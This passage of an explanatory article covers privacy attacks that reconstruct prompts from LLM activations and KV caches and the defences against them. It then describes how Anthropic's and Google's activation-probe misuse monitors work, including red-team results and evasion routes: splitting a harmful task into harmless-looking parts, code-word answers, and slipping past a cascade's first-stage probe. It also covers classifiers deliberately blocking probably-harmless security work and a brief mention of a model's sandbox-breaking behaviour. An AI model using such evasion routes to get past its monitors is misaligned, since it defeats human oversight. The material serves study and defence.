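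The attack also worked well on long prompts other than the 4,112-token one. With the best settings, its reconstructions of the 25 longest prompts in each of two medical collections scored 96.7 and 97.9 on average, although each contained at least one error. The attack was even more successful against Qwen2.5-Coder, recovering 64% of the long prompts in one programming collection exactly.

Dong and colleagues also tested an attacker who doesn't have the weights but can collect activations for their own texts. This attacker trains a second model to translate activations into text. The method reached an F1 score of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens, but it failed on programming prompts when trained on a different kind of text. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects less against someone who already works with the activations, such as an outside safety auditor.

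The researchers tested four simple remedies, including storing activations less precisely and adding random noise. Each one either failed to stop the attack that works without the model's weights or badly damaged the model's answers. An organisation that saves activations to train or check a safety monitor should therefore assume that it is saving users' prompts.

### Caches on disks and networks

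Operators usually protect prompts with encrypted connections and limits on who may read the logs. The cache holds the same text in another form, but Luo and colleagues write that services almost always process, send and store it without encryption because it is so large.

The amount of cached data at risk is growing. *LMCache* (2025) reports that, in real deployments, more of the cache no longer fits in GPU memory and engines reuse more of what they have moved elsewhere.

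If the insurer's servers write their caches to a shared disk, each customer's policy and question can be recovered from that disk and any backup of it. Deleting a customer's chat log doesn't delete the conversation if the cache files remain, so those files need the same access limits and deletion dates as the log.

Transfers between machines carry the same risk. vLLM doesn't protect this traffic itself, so an intruder who can listen on the internal network can collect the prompt of every request that passes from a prefill machine to a decode machine.

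GPU memory can also leak data. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) cites an earlier attack, LeftoverLocals, that reconstructed a model's answers from data in the GPU's local memory.

### KV-Cloak, a cheap disguise

Luo and colleagues wanted a defence fast enough to use on every request. Their method, KV-Cloak, disguises each block before it leaves the GPU. If $K$ is a table with one row for each token's key, the engine stores

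$$K' = S P (K + A) M$$

Here $S$ and $M$ are secret matrices that mix the rows and the columns. $P$ shuffles the rows and changes with every block. $A$ adds unusually large numbers in known places, which let the engine recover the original row order later. The engine treats the values the same way.

The engine can undo $S$, $A$ and $M$ but never has to restore the original order. Attention adds up contributions from all the stored tokens, which gives the same result in any order, and the keys already carry the tokens' positions. The operator can also build $M$ into the model's weights in advance, which removes most of the work during a request.

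With the disguise in place, all three attacks recovered almost nothing, and speed and accuracy barely changed. The disguise took 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, or 0.45% of the time needed to compute that cache. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed the same for all six models tested, and scores on SQuAD changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Differential privacy, which adds random noise, did much worse. Its parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the level of protection, with strong protection at around 1 to 10. Luo and colleagues had to set it at 100 million because stricter levels made the model useless. Even then, Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell from 66.8% to 28.3%, and the improved collision attack still scored between 0.966 and 0.994 on ROUGE-L against Llama-3.2-1B, depending on the layer.

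#### How KV-Cloak failed

In November 2026, about nine months after the conference, Yi, Cheng and colleagues reported in *When Shuffling Fails* that they could recover every token in every complete block KV-Cloak protected. They tested 3,000 real prompts on eleven models with up to 32 billion weights, as well as caches from a running copy of vLLM. KV-Cloak's developers acknowledged the vulnerability on 17 November.

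Yi and colleagues found that an attacker can work out the secrets without trying every possible shuffle, which Luo and colleagues had argued would be necessary. A block of 16 tokens has $16!$ shuffles, or about 21 trillion, but for some inputs an attacker can choose, almost all of them have the same visible effect. That leaves 16 distinguishable cases, few enough for the attacker to work out the secrets. The attacker can then apply them to other people's blocks, because $S$, $A$ and $M$ stay the same from one request to the next and only the shuffle changes.

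The attacker needs the model's weights and the protected blocks of both their own requests and the victim's. If the service uses a public model, a customer who also runs its storage system would have all of this.

The attack recovers the tokens in each block but not their order. When the researchers used a language model to guess the order, it put 29% of the tokens in the right place and completely restored one of 602 prompts. Even unordered tokens can reveal a secret if the attacker already knows enough about the prompt. In a test with 100 invented requests, the attacker knew the surrounding text and had a list of 100 possible passwords, card numbers or similar values. Using the unordered tokens, the attacker identified the right value 97.5% of the time.

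Changing the secrets cut recovery to 0.4%, but only until the attacker repeated the preparation with the new ones. Frequent changes would limit how many requests one successful attack exposes. Yi and colleagues caution that a modified design isn't secure just because this attack fails. They found the same weakness in the shuffling of two other published schemes but didn't carry out a full attack on either.

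### What ordinary encryption costs

Luo and colleagues rejected standard encryption because it was too slow. In their test, AES, the cipher that protects most disks and internet traffic, took 3,021 milliseconds per gigabyte. That is almost as long as recomputing the cache, which would make storing it pointless.

Later measurements suggest this figure is far too high for a well-built system. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured AES-encrypted transfers between a server's main processor and its GPU at about 10 gigabytes a second, or roughly 100 milliseconds per gigabyte. A single processor core could encrypt nearly 14 gigabytes a second. Luo and colleagues had used a simple program that ran its steps one after another.

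Applied to the insurer's 10,000-token request, the figures come out as follows. They come from different machines, so the comparison is rough.

| Method | Milliseconds per GB | Time for 1.31 GB |
|---|---|---|
| KV-Cloak | 15 | 0.02 seconds |
| AES at 10 GB a second | 100 | 0.13 seconds |
| AES in Luo and colleagues' test | 3,021 | 4.0 seconds |
| Computing the cache again | 3,439 | 4.5 seconds |

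At the faster rate, encryption adds about 3% to the time needed to compute the cache. That is several times the overhead of KV-Cloak, but cryptographers have tested this kind of protection for decades.

Yi and colleagues propose VeilKV, which encrypts the cache with AES and adds a code that reveals any change to it. Each private part of the cache is tied to one customer and one request, but customers can share a common prefix. In tests, VeilKV rejected all 493,640 altered or mismatched pieces of cache, and the model's output stayed identical. It would therefore also catch an intruder who rewrites stored state, as in the History Swapping attack, but it can't detect errors that were already in the state when the engine encrypted it.

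The prototype is slow. For prompts of up to 767 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, it took between 103 and 555 milliseconds to protect the cache and between 37 and 494 milliseconds to restore it. KV-Cloak took about 33 milliseconds to protect it and 51 to restore it. Most of the difference comes from moving the data to the main processor and encrypting it there.

This kind of encryption protects the cache if someone steals a disk, copies a backup or listens on the network. But the engine has to decrypt the cache before using it, so the server needs the key. An operator, or an intruder with the operator's rights, can usually read the key, or read the vectors once they are decrypted.

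### Hiding memory from the operator

Confidential computing tries to close this gap in hardware. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never has. It also produces a signed record of the program that started inside, which a customer can check before sending any data. This check is called attestation. NVIDIA has extended the protection to its H100 and Blackwell GPUs and to the link between the GPU and the main processor. Blackwell also encrypts the links between GPUs.

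Confidential inference has moved beyond research, though it's hard to say how far. According to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Google Cloud's documentation describes confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs, so customers can rent the hardware. *OTRO* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are assembling confidential services for language models on NVIDIA's hardware. Luo and colleagues also cite Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which the company described in 2024. These examples don't establish that most commercial requests already run this way.

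Speed is no longer a strong objection. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4% to 8% of throughput on H100 GPUs, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200 in June 2026:

| B200 set-up | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs | About 3% |
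| One GPU, SGLang as shipped, in an unfavourable mode | 35% to 39% |

Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which makes confidential computing software, so they have an interest in reporting a low figure. But their comparison was fair, because they used the same machine and disks and changed only whether the protection was on.

The large loss in the last row comes from the way the software uses the protected link. Every instruction the main processor sends to the GPU takes longer when encrypted, and some copies that normally run in the background have to finish before the next step starts. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) also attributes the slowdown on Blackwell to this link, where transfers have to queue. Calculations inside the GPU run at nearly full speed.

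That affects the KV cache, because an engine that moves blocks to main memory sends them over the same link. PipeLLM, an earlier system, reduces the delay by encrypting data before the engine requests it, while the GPU is busy with other work.

#### When the cache leaves the protected area

Confidential computing protects the cache only while it stays inside the protected hardware. Luo and colleagues argue that fast confidential services move the cache to ordinary memory or shared storage because it is too large to keep inside. The operator can then read it without defeating the hardware's protections. Luo and colleagues assumed this situation in their three attacks.

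A service can encrypt the cache before moving it elsewhere, or keep it in protected main memory. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) proposes the second option. A small trusted program sets aside memory that the serving engine can't read, moves blocks in and out for the engine, and records which user owns each block. This avoids the overhead of encrypting the blocks, but requires enough protected memory.

Asad and Grunseid didn't measure transfers between machines, and they expect these to be harder to protect efficiently. Their low figures therefore don't cover services that run prefill and decode on separate machines.

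#### Published limits of the guarantee

The protection also has limits by design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, explains that an operator can still shut the service down and that the system doesn't promise to resist sophisticated physical attacks. The software inside the protected virtual machine has full control of the GPU, so a flaw in that software can expose everything. *GELO* adds that some confidential GPU models don't encrypt their main memory. Those models rely on the GPU's access controls to keep outsiders away from the cache.

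Researchers have also broken guarantees the hardware was supposed to provide. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists three recent attacks on the way processors use memory: BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The last two involve a device placed between the processor and its memory chips. Few outsiders could install one, but data centre staff could, and confidential computing is meant to exclude them too. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites other attacks that need only control of the host's software. The attacker either runs the protected program one instruction at a time and observes its behaviour, or interrupts it at chosen moments.

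Confidential computing also does not change how the engine behaves. If two customers share a cache inside the protected area, one can still use response times to test what the other has sent, and a faulty cache key can still retrieve the wrong customer's state.

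## Anthropic's activation probes for Claude

Anthropic uses activation probes to read the inference-time state of its Claude models and detect misuse. It first developed the probes to catch requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Since June 2026 it has also used them to screen all traffic to Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, an older safeguard from 2025, did the same job without using activations. They are separate language models that read prompts and answers and block those that break a written list of rules. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

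The extra computing came from running other language models over text that Claude had already processed. Claude's own activations might show that a request is harmful, and reading them takes very little computing.

### Linear probes and the 2025 study

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For the activation $h_t$ of the token at position $t$,

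$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}$$

The score $z_t$ can be any number, and the second formula turns it into a probability of harm. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 3 gives 95%. Developers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples without changing the model's weights. A probe this simple works only if harmful text shifts the activations in a fairly consistent direction.

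In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether probes could compete with separate classifiers. They trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that people had written to attack earlier safeguards. All the monitors received only the prompt, not the answer.

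They compared three kinds of probe:

- The mean probe averages the activations of all tokens and scores the result once.
- The moving-average probe scores every token, keeps a running average of the scores and reports the highest value it reaches.
- The suffix probe adds a question at the end, asking whether the text is harmful, and scores the activation of the last token.

The mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which cost 0.6% as much to run as the main model. A few dangerous tokens hardly affect the average of a long text. In the insurer's 10,000-token request, 50 such tokens would make up 0.5% of it. (Long texts also caused trouble for Google's probes, which the next section covers.)

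The other two probes performed about as well as classifiers that use 2% to 9% as much compute as the main model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that the moving-average probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model and the suffix probe 3%, although the first figure is only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the architecture secret. When the moving-average probe screened prompts for a large classifier, the two together used less than a tenth of the compute of the large classifier alone, with no significant loss of performance.

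Nobody in this study attacked the probes directly. The attack prompts came from people trying to defeat other safeguards on other models. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the target model.

### Scoring an answer while Claude writes it

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues extended the method to answers. They joined the activations from all of the model's layers into one long vector and scored it at every token. Using fewer layers let more attacks through.

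A monitor that can interrupt an answer has to classify it before it is complete. But each training label applies to a whole exchange, the prompt plus the finished answer, and doesn't show where the harmful part begins. The researchers changed the training in two ways to deal with this.

First, they averaged the scores over 16 tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose one token in a harmless answer scores 8, while the 15 tokens before it each score −2. The score of 8 alone would correspond to a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average over all 16 tokens is −1.4, which corresponds to about 20%. A harmful passage usually raises the scores of many tokens in a row, so its average stays high.

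Second, they gave the most suspicious positions more weight in the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t \, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar{z}_s/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, $\sigma$ converts a score to a probability, and $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The constant $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much more weight high scores get. With $\tau = 1$, a position with an average score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3.

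The weighting matters when a harmless and a harmful exchange start in the same way, for example with a question about fertiliser before one turns to gardening and the other to explosives. If every position counted equally, training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless. With the weighting, the probe can give the opening a low score at almost no penalty, as long as it gives the part about explosives a high one.

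In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the probe's worst false alarm. This suits a monitor that checks text as it is generated, because a single alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

When Claude is generating text, the system replaces the 16-token average with a running one:

$$e_t = \alpha z_t + (1 - \alpha)\, e_{t-1}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight of old scores decays. The system stores only one number between tokens, whereas a 16-token average would also require the previous scores. The researchers didn't try training with the running average, so the probe runs with a slightly different rule from the one used in training.

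Anthropic tested a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with every monitor set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beating one about a third that size. Leaving out both the averaging and the weighting gave the worst results. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is a drawback for a monitor aimed at chemistry and biology.

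### The cost of a probe

To estimate the cost, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which they assumed to have 46 layers with 4,096 numbers per activation. A probe on all layers needs one multiplication and one addition for each number:

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 = 376{,}832 \text{ operations per token}$$

At two operations per weight, even a small separate classifier with 4 billion weights takes

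$$2 \times 4 \times 10^9 = 8 \text{ billion operations per token}$$

which is about 21,000 times as many. The exact architecture hardly matters. If the model had twice as many layers and its activations were twice as wide, the probe would need 1.5 million operations, still less than a five-thousandth of the classifier's cost. The estimate covers only the arithmetic, however, and leaves out the engineering needed to get activations out of a serving engine.

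### Combining the probe with a second classifier

Because the probe takes so little compute, Anthropic can run it on everything and use a better classifier only where the probe flags something suspicious. In this two-stage cascade, many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

The second stage is an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. The older classifiers judged the two separately, and red-teamers exploited this by scattering a harmful request through harmless text or getting Claude to answer in code words. (Such disguises also made Claude less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49% and 32%.) The exchange classifier checks the answer repeatedly as Claude writes it, and prompt caching keeps the compute this requires manageable.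 It still used 50% more compute than the older pair when it read all traffic.

If the first stage costs $C_1$, the second costs $C_2$, and the first passes on a share $f$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The smaller model used a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the larger model on everything. With a probe as the first stage, that stage's compute, $C_1$, is close to zero. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's compute.

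The final system doesn't discard the probe's opinion once the second classifier has read the exchange. It combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −4, the combined score is −0.7. A classifier score that strongly indicates the exchange is harmless can therefore outweigh a mildly suspicious probe score.

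Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On the red-teaming exchanges, the two ranked the attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did. Together they stopped more attacks than either did alone, and weighting them equally worked almost as well as using the best weights. The researchers chose the best weights on the same attacks they used for measurement, which somewhat overstates the combination's performance.

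Cascades also have a weakness that the 2025 study had already identified. The second classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so an attacker just has to get past the probe.

### A month of real traffic

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without affecting the answers. Out of every million exchanges, the probe would have cleared 945,000 by itself and passed 55,000 to the second classifier. The system flagged about 500 of those 55,000 for refusal, or less than 1%.

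At the first generation's published rate of 0.38%, there would have been 3,800 refusals. Anthropic's claim of an 87% reduction rests on this comparison. The improvement looks smaller next to the other systems in the paper:

| System | Extra compute (last generation = 100%) | Refusals per million queries | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 730 | 13 | 695,000 |
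| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 380 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 360 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5% | 500 | 1 | 198,000 |

The probe-based cascade uses by far the least compute, but it refuses more often than the two systems before it. It's unclear how many of the 500 refusals would have been mistakes. Anthropic's summary describes them as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's count includes every refusal. The false positive rate is therefore at most about 0.05%. The shadow deployment doesn't give a false negative rate, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

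#### What "40 times cheaper" compares

Anthropic has published several figures for the saving, each with a different baseline:

| Figure | Compared with |
|---|---|
| 100 times cheaper | Running the Haiku classifier on every exchange in a test set |
| 40 times cheaper | The exchange classifier alone, on real traffic |
| 8 times cheaper | The cascade of two language models |
| 3.5% of the overhead | The extra compute of the last generation |
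| About 1% extra compute | The cost of running Claude Opus 4.0 itself |

These figures are consistent. The exchange classifier's 150% divided by 3.5% is about 43, which the paper rounds to 40. If the last generation added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, close to the 1% that Anthropic quotes. The match is only rough because the safeguards protected different models.

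### Attempts to break the system

Red-teamers tried to obtain detailed answers to eight CBRN questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. In about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours, the red-teamers found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

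One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is a rate of 0.005 per thousand, the lowest of the four systems. At the exchange classifier's rate, the same number of attempts would turn up 1.75 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. Even at the last generation's rate, one or none would turn up about 12% of the time. The result is consistent with the claim that Anthropic saved money without losing protection, but a single discovery is too little evidence to show that the cheapest system is also the strongest.

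A bounty programme can also miss a universal jailbreak. The programme for the cascade of two language models found none, but experts working outside it found at least one, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### The cyber safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They have the same weights, but Fable is for the public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a probe screens all of Fable's traffic for harmful cyber use and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model. That model decides, in combination with the probe's verdict, whether to block them. (Fable also has a safeguard against its use in AI development, which a later section covers.)

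In most products, a block causes Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, to answer instead. In a test that asked Fable to exploit flaws in a web browser's code, the safeguard flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

Anthropic gave extra weight to long tool-use tasks in the training examples because it considers them the main route to large-scale abuse. The blocks also cover "dual-use" work, which could serve attackers or defenders.

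#### Tests before the release

Several groups attacked the safeguard before the launch:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; later, some malicious tasks of several steps, but no reliable way to complete long ones |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks that each worked on one simple task |
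| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one method, and about five on another | One working browser exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
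| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | 30 public jailbreak techniques | No harmful answers to single questions |

The UK institute's result, the least favourable, deserves the most weight because its experts attacked the real safeguards with their own methods. The unnamed partner's perfect score doesn't contradict it, because that partner used techniques already in circulation, which a developer can train against. The institute described its findings as interim and said the time it needed was not a measure of the safeguard's strength.

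The public bounty was much larger, but participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or go back to an earlier point after a block. They also faced a different probe, because a probe fits the activations of one model and Anthropic had to train another for Opus 4.8 on the same data. The many failed attempts against Opus are therefore weaker evidence about Fable's probe than about the second classifier, which was the same for both.

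Anthropic expected the safeguard to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts and planned to update it quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak.

### Changes after the release

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration.

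Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic doesn't specify whether it changed the probe, the second classifier or both. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks new ones. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

These false alarms occur partly because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A minor jailbreak then unlocks only those requests, not the dangerous ones. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model.

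Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, kept the two stages but changed what they block. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, users may now look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have. The safeguard still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which are often all that attackers have. Anthropic now says the probe passes on traffic "related to cyber" use in general, whereas it previously said the probe passed on suspicious traffic. If the probe itself has changed, and not just the wording, more of the judgement about intent now falls to the second classifier.

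Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. In roughly 74 hours, Trajectory Labs couldn't get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, its testers divided a task into parts that looked harmless and obtained an exploit with the help of a weaker model. They never gave Fable the target or the overall goal. A monitor that scores one conversation at a time has little chance of detecting this, however good its probe is. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results alone.

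#### A check that reuses the cache

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used a method similar to the suffix probe of 2025. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude writes a brief assessment of whether the conversation may be harmful. The conversation is already in the KV cache, so this takes only a few more tokens.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that on Fable 5, their method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. That rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, which is too many for automatic blocking. The assessments include a priority score for human review, where false alarms do less damage. The 78% and 94% figures are measured against the stronger classifier's flags, so they exclude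 any harmful conversations that classifier missed.

### The burden on legitimate users

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a switch to the older model. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on false alarms. It also isn't comparable with the CBRN system's 0.05% refusal rate, because it covers several safeguards and counts whole sessions rather than single exchanges. If blocks were independent, a rate of 0.05% per exchange would produce at least one block in about 2.5% of 50-exchange sessions.

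The 5% figure is also an average, and security specialists probably have a far larger share of their sessions interrupted, since most people never ask about software flaws. Some specialists complained in June that Fable blocked even routine code analysis, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. The article attributes the blocks to keyword filters, which doesn't match Anthropic's design or 10a Labs' finding that the classifiers responded to the wider pattern of a task. However, a user who sees only the block can't tell which kind of filter caused it.

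The blogger thezvi defended the trade-off in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that without the safeguards, Anthropic wouldn't have released Fable to the public, and everyone would have had to use Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. This argument is persuasive for most users, but less so for a security team whose main work triggers the safeguards, since that team gets Opus for the tasks it cares about and pays for a model it can't fully use.

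Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1. The model still blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

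Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, released in November, cut cyber blocks by about another 60% in early testing. Anthropic measured the two reductions differently, but if they multiplied, about one in six of the original blocks would remain. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Both reductions count all blocks, so they don't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes.

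People whose work still triggers the safeguard can apply to a verification programme for wider access. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Eligible business customers can avoid this for now, and Anthropic is preparing a version of the monitoring for data stored in customers' own systems.

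## Google's activation probes for Gemini

Google's Gemini models accept prompts of about a million tokens. A probe trained on short prompts can easily miss a request for help with a cyberattack buried in a prompt that long. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to solve this problem. Its probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect such requests.

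Cyber misuse is hard for any monitor to detect because a request to find flaws in a program may come from an attacker or from the program's owner, and either request looks much like ordinary coding work. Google's probes also use less information than Anthropic's. They read only the prompt, while Anthropic's also score the answer, and they use one middle layer of the model instead of all the layers.

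### How a long prompt hides a short request

Google's simplest probe is an averaged linear probe, like the mean probe in Anthropic's 2025 study. It averages all the tokens' scores. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is positive if the harmful tokens score more than 1. In a 900,000-token prompt, they would have to score more than 8,999.

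A lower threshold wouldn't help much. If the harmful tokens scored 8, they would raise the long prompt's average score by only 0.001, far less than the normal variation between harmless prompts.

### Three other ways to combine the scores

An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. It first passes the activation of each token $j$ through a small neural network, which produces a shorter vector $y_j$. Each of the probe's heads then has two learned vectors. One, $q_h$, determines how much weight a token gets, and the other, $v_h$, determines its score:

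$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_h \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j} \, (v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}$$

Training can make the probe put far more weight on suspicious tokens, but every token keeps some weight, so 900,000 small weights can add up to more than 100 large ones.

MultiMax, one of Google's new designs, drops the average and keeps only the highest score that each head finds:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_h \max_j \, (v_h \cdot y_j)$$

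Harmless text can no longer dilute a harmful passage, but a longer prompt gives harmless tokens more chances to score highly by accident.

The maximum of rolling means is a compromise. The probe slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest result. For one head,

$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j} \, (v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

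An invented example shows how the four methods differ. A harmful passage has three tokens, each with a score of 4 and 20 times the attention weight of an ordinary token. Ordinary tokens score −3. The probes have one head, the window covers three tokens, and a result above zero raises an alarm. In the last row, the text is harmless, but one token scores 5 with no extra weight.

| Text | Mean | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling means |
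|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens, 3 of them harmful | 0.5 | 3.7 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 tokens, 3 of them harmful | −3.0 | −2.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, one with a high score | −3.0 | −3.0 | 5 | −0.3 |

The mean and the attention probe detect the passage only in the short text. MultiMax also detects it in the long text, but scores the harmless text even higher, so no threshold could separate the two. The rolling mean classifies all three texts correctly because it averages the stray token's score with the lower scores of neighbouring tokens. It can still fail if the stray token also has 20 times the normal weight, since its window would then score about 4.3.

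These probes can run as the tokens arrive, without going back over earlier ones. For each head, an attention probe only has to store its current result $A_n$ and the total weight so far, $Z_n$. When a token with weight $e^{s}$ and score $v$ arrives, it updates both:

$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + e^{s}, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \frac{e^{s}}{Z_{n+1}} (v - A_n)$$

The rolling version also has to store the last few tokens' scores and the highest window score so far. In both versions, computation grows linearly with prompt length.

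### Training and test data

Kramár and colleagues wanted to know how a probe copes with text unlike its training examples, so they kept several kinds of prompt out of training:

| Kind of prompt | Training | Setting thresholds | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attack requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
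| Attacks that build up over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts, harmless or harmful | No | No | Yes |
| Jailbreaks and rewritten attacks | No | No | Yes |

The training set was small, with 3,175 examples, including 1,928 short attack requests but only 41 attacks over several turns. No prompt appeared in more than one of the three sets, and the sets drew their ordinary prompts from different sources. For example, the ordinary prompts in the training set came from one Google product, while those in the final test came from another and were all about coding.

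The researchers built the long prompts by surrounding a short request with related public source code, producing prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They put the harmful requests at the beginning, at the end or just before the last body of code. This tests whether a probe can find one compact request in a large amount of harmless text. An attacker could instead spread the harmful material thinly through the whole prompt, and a ten-token window might not help detect it.

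The researchers set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its errors, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The first weight is the largest because attacks are rare, and even a low false positive rate on ordinary traffic would affect many people. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting values and kept the version that did best on the validation data.

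### Results on long prompts

The table compares the probes with three Gemini models that classified each prompt as an attack or not. The last column gives the weighted error over all nine test sets, including those not shown in the table.

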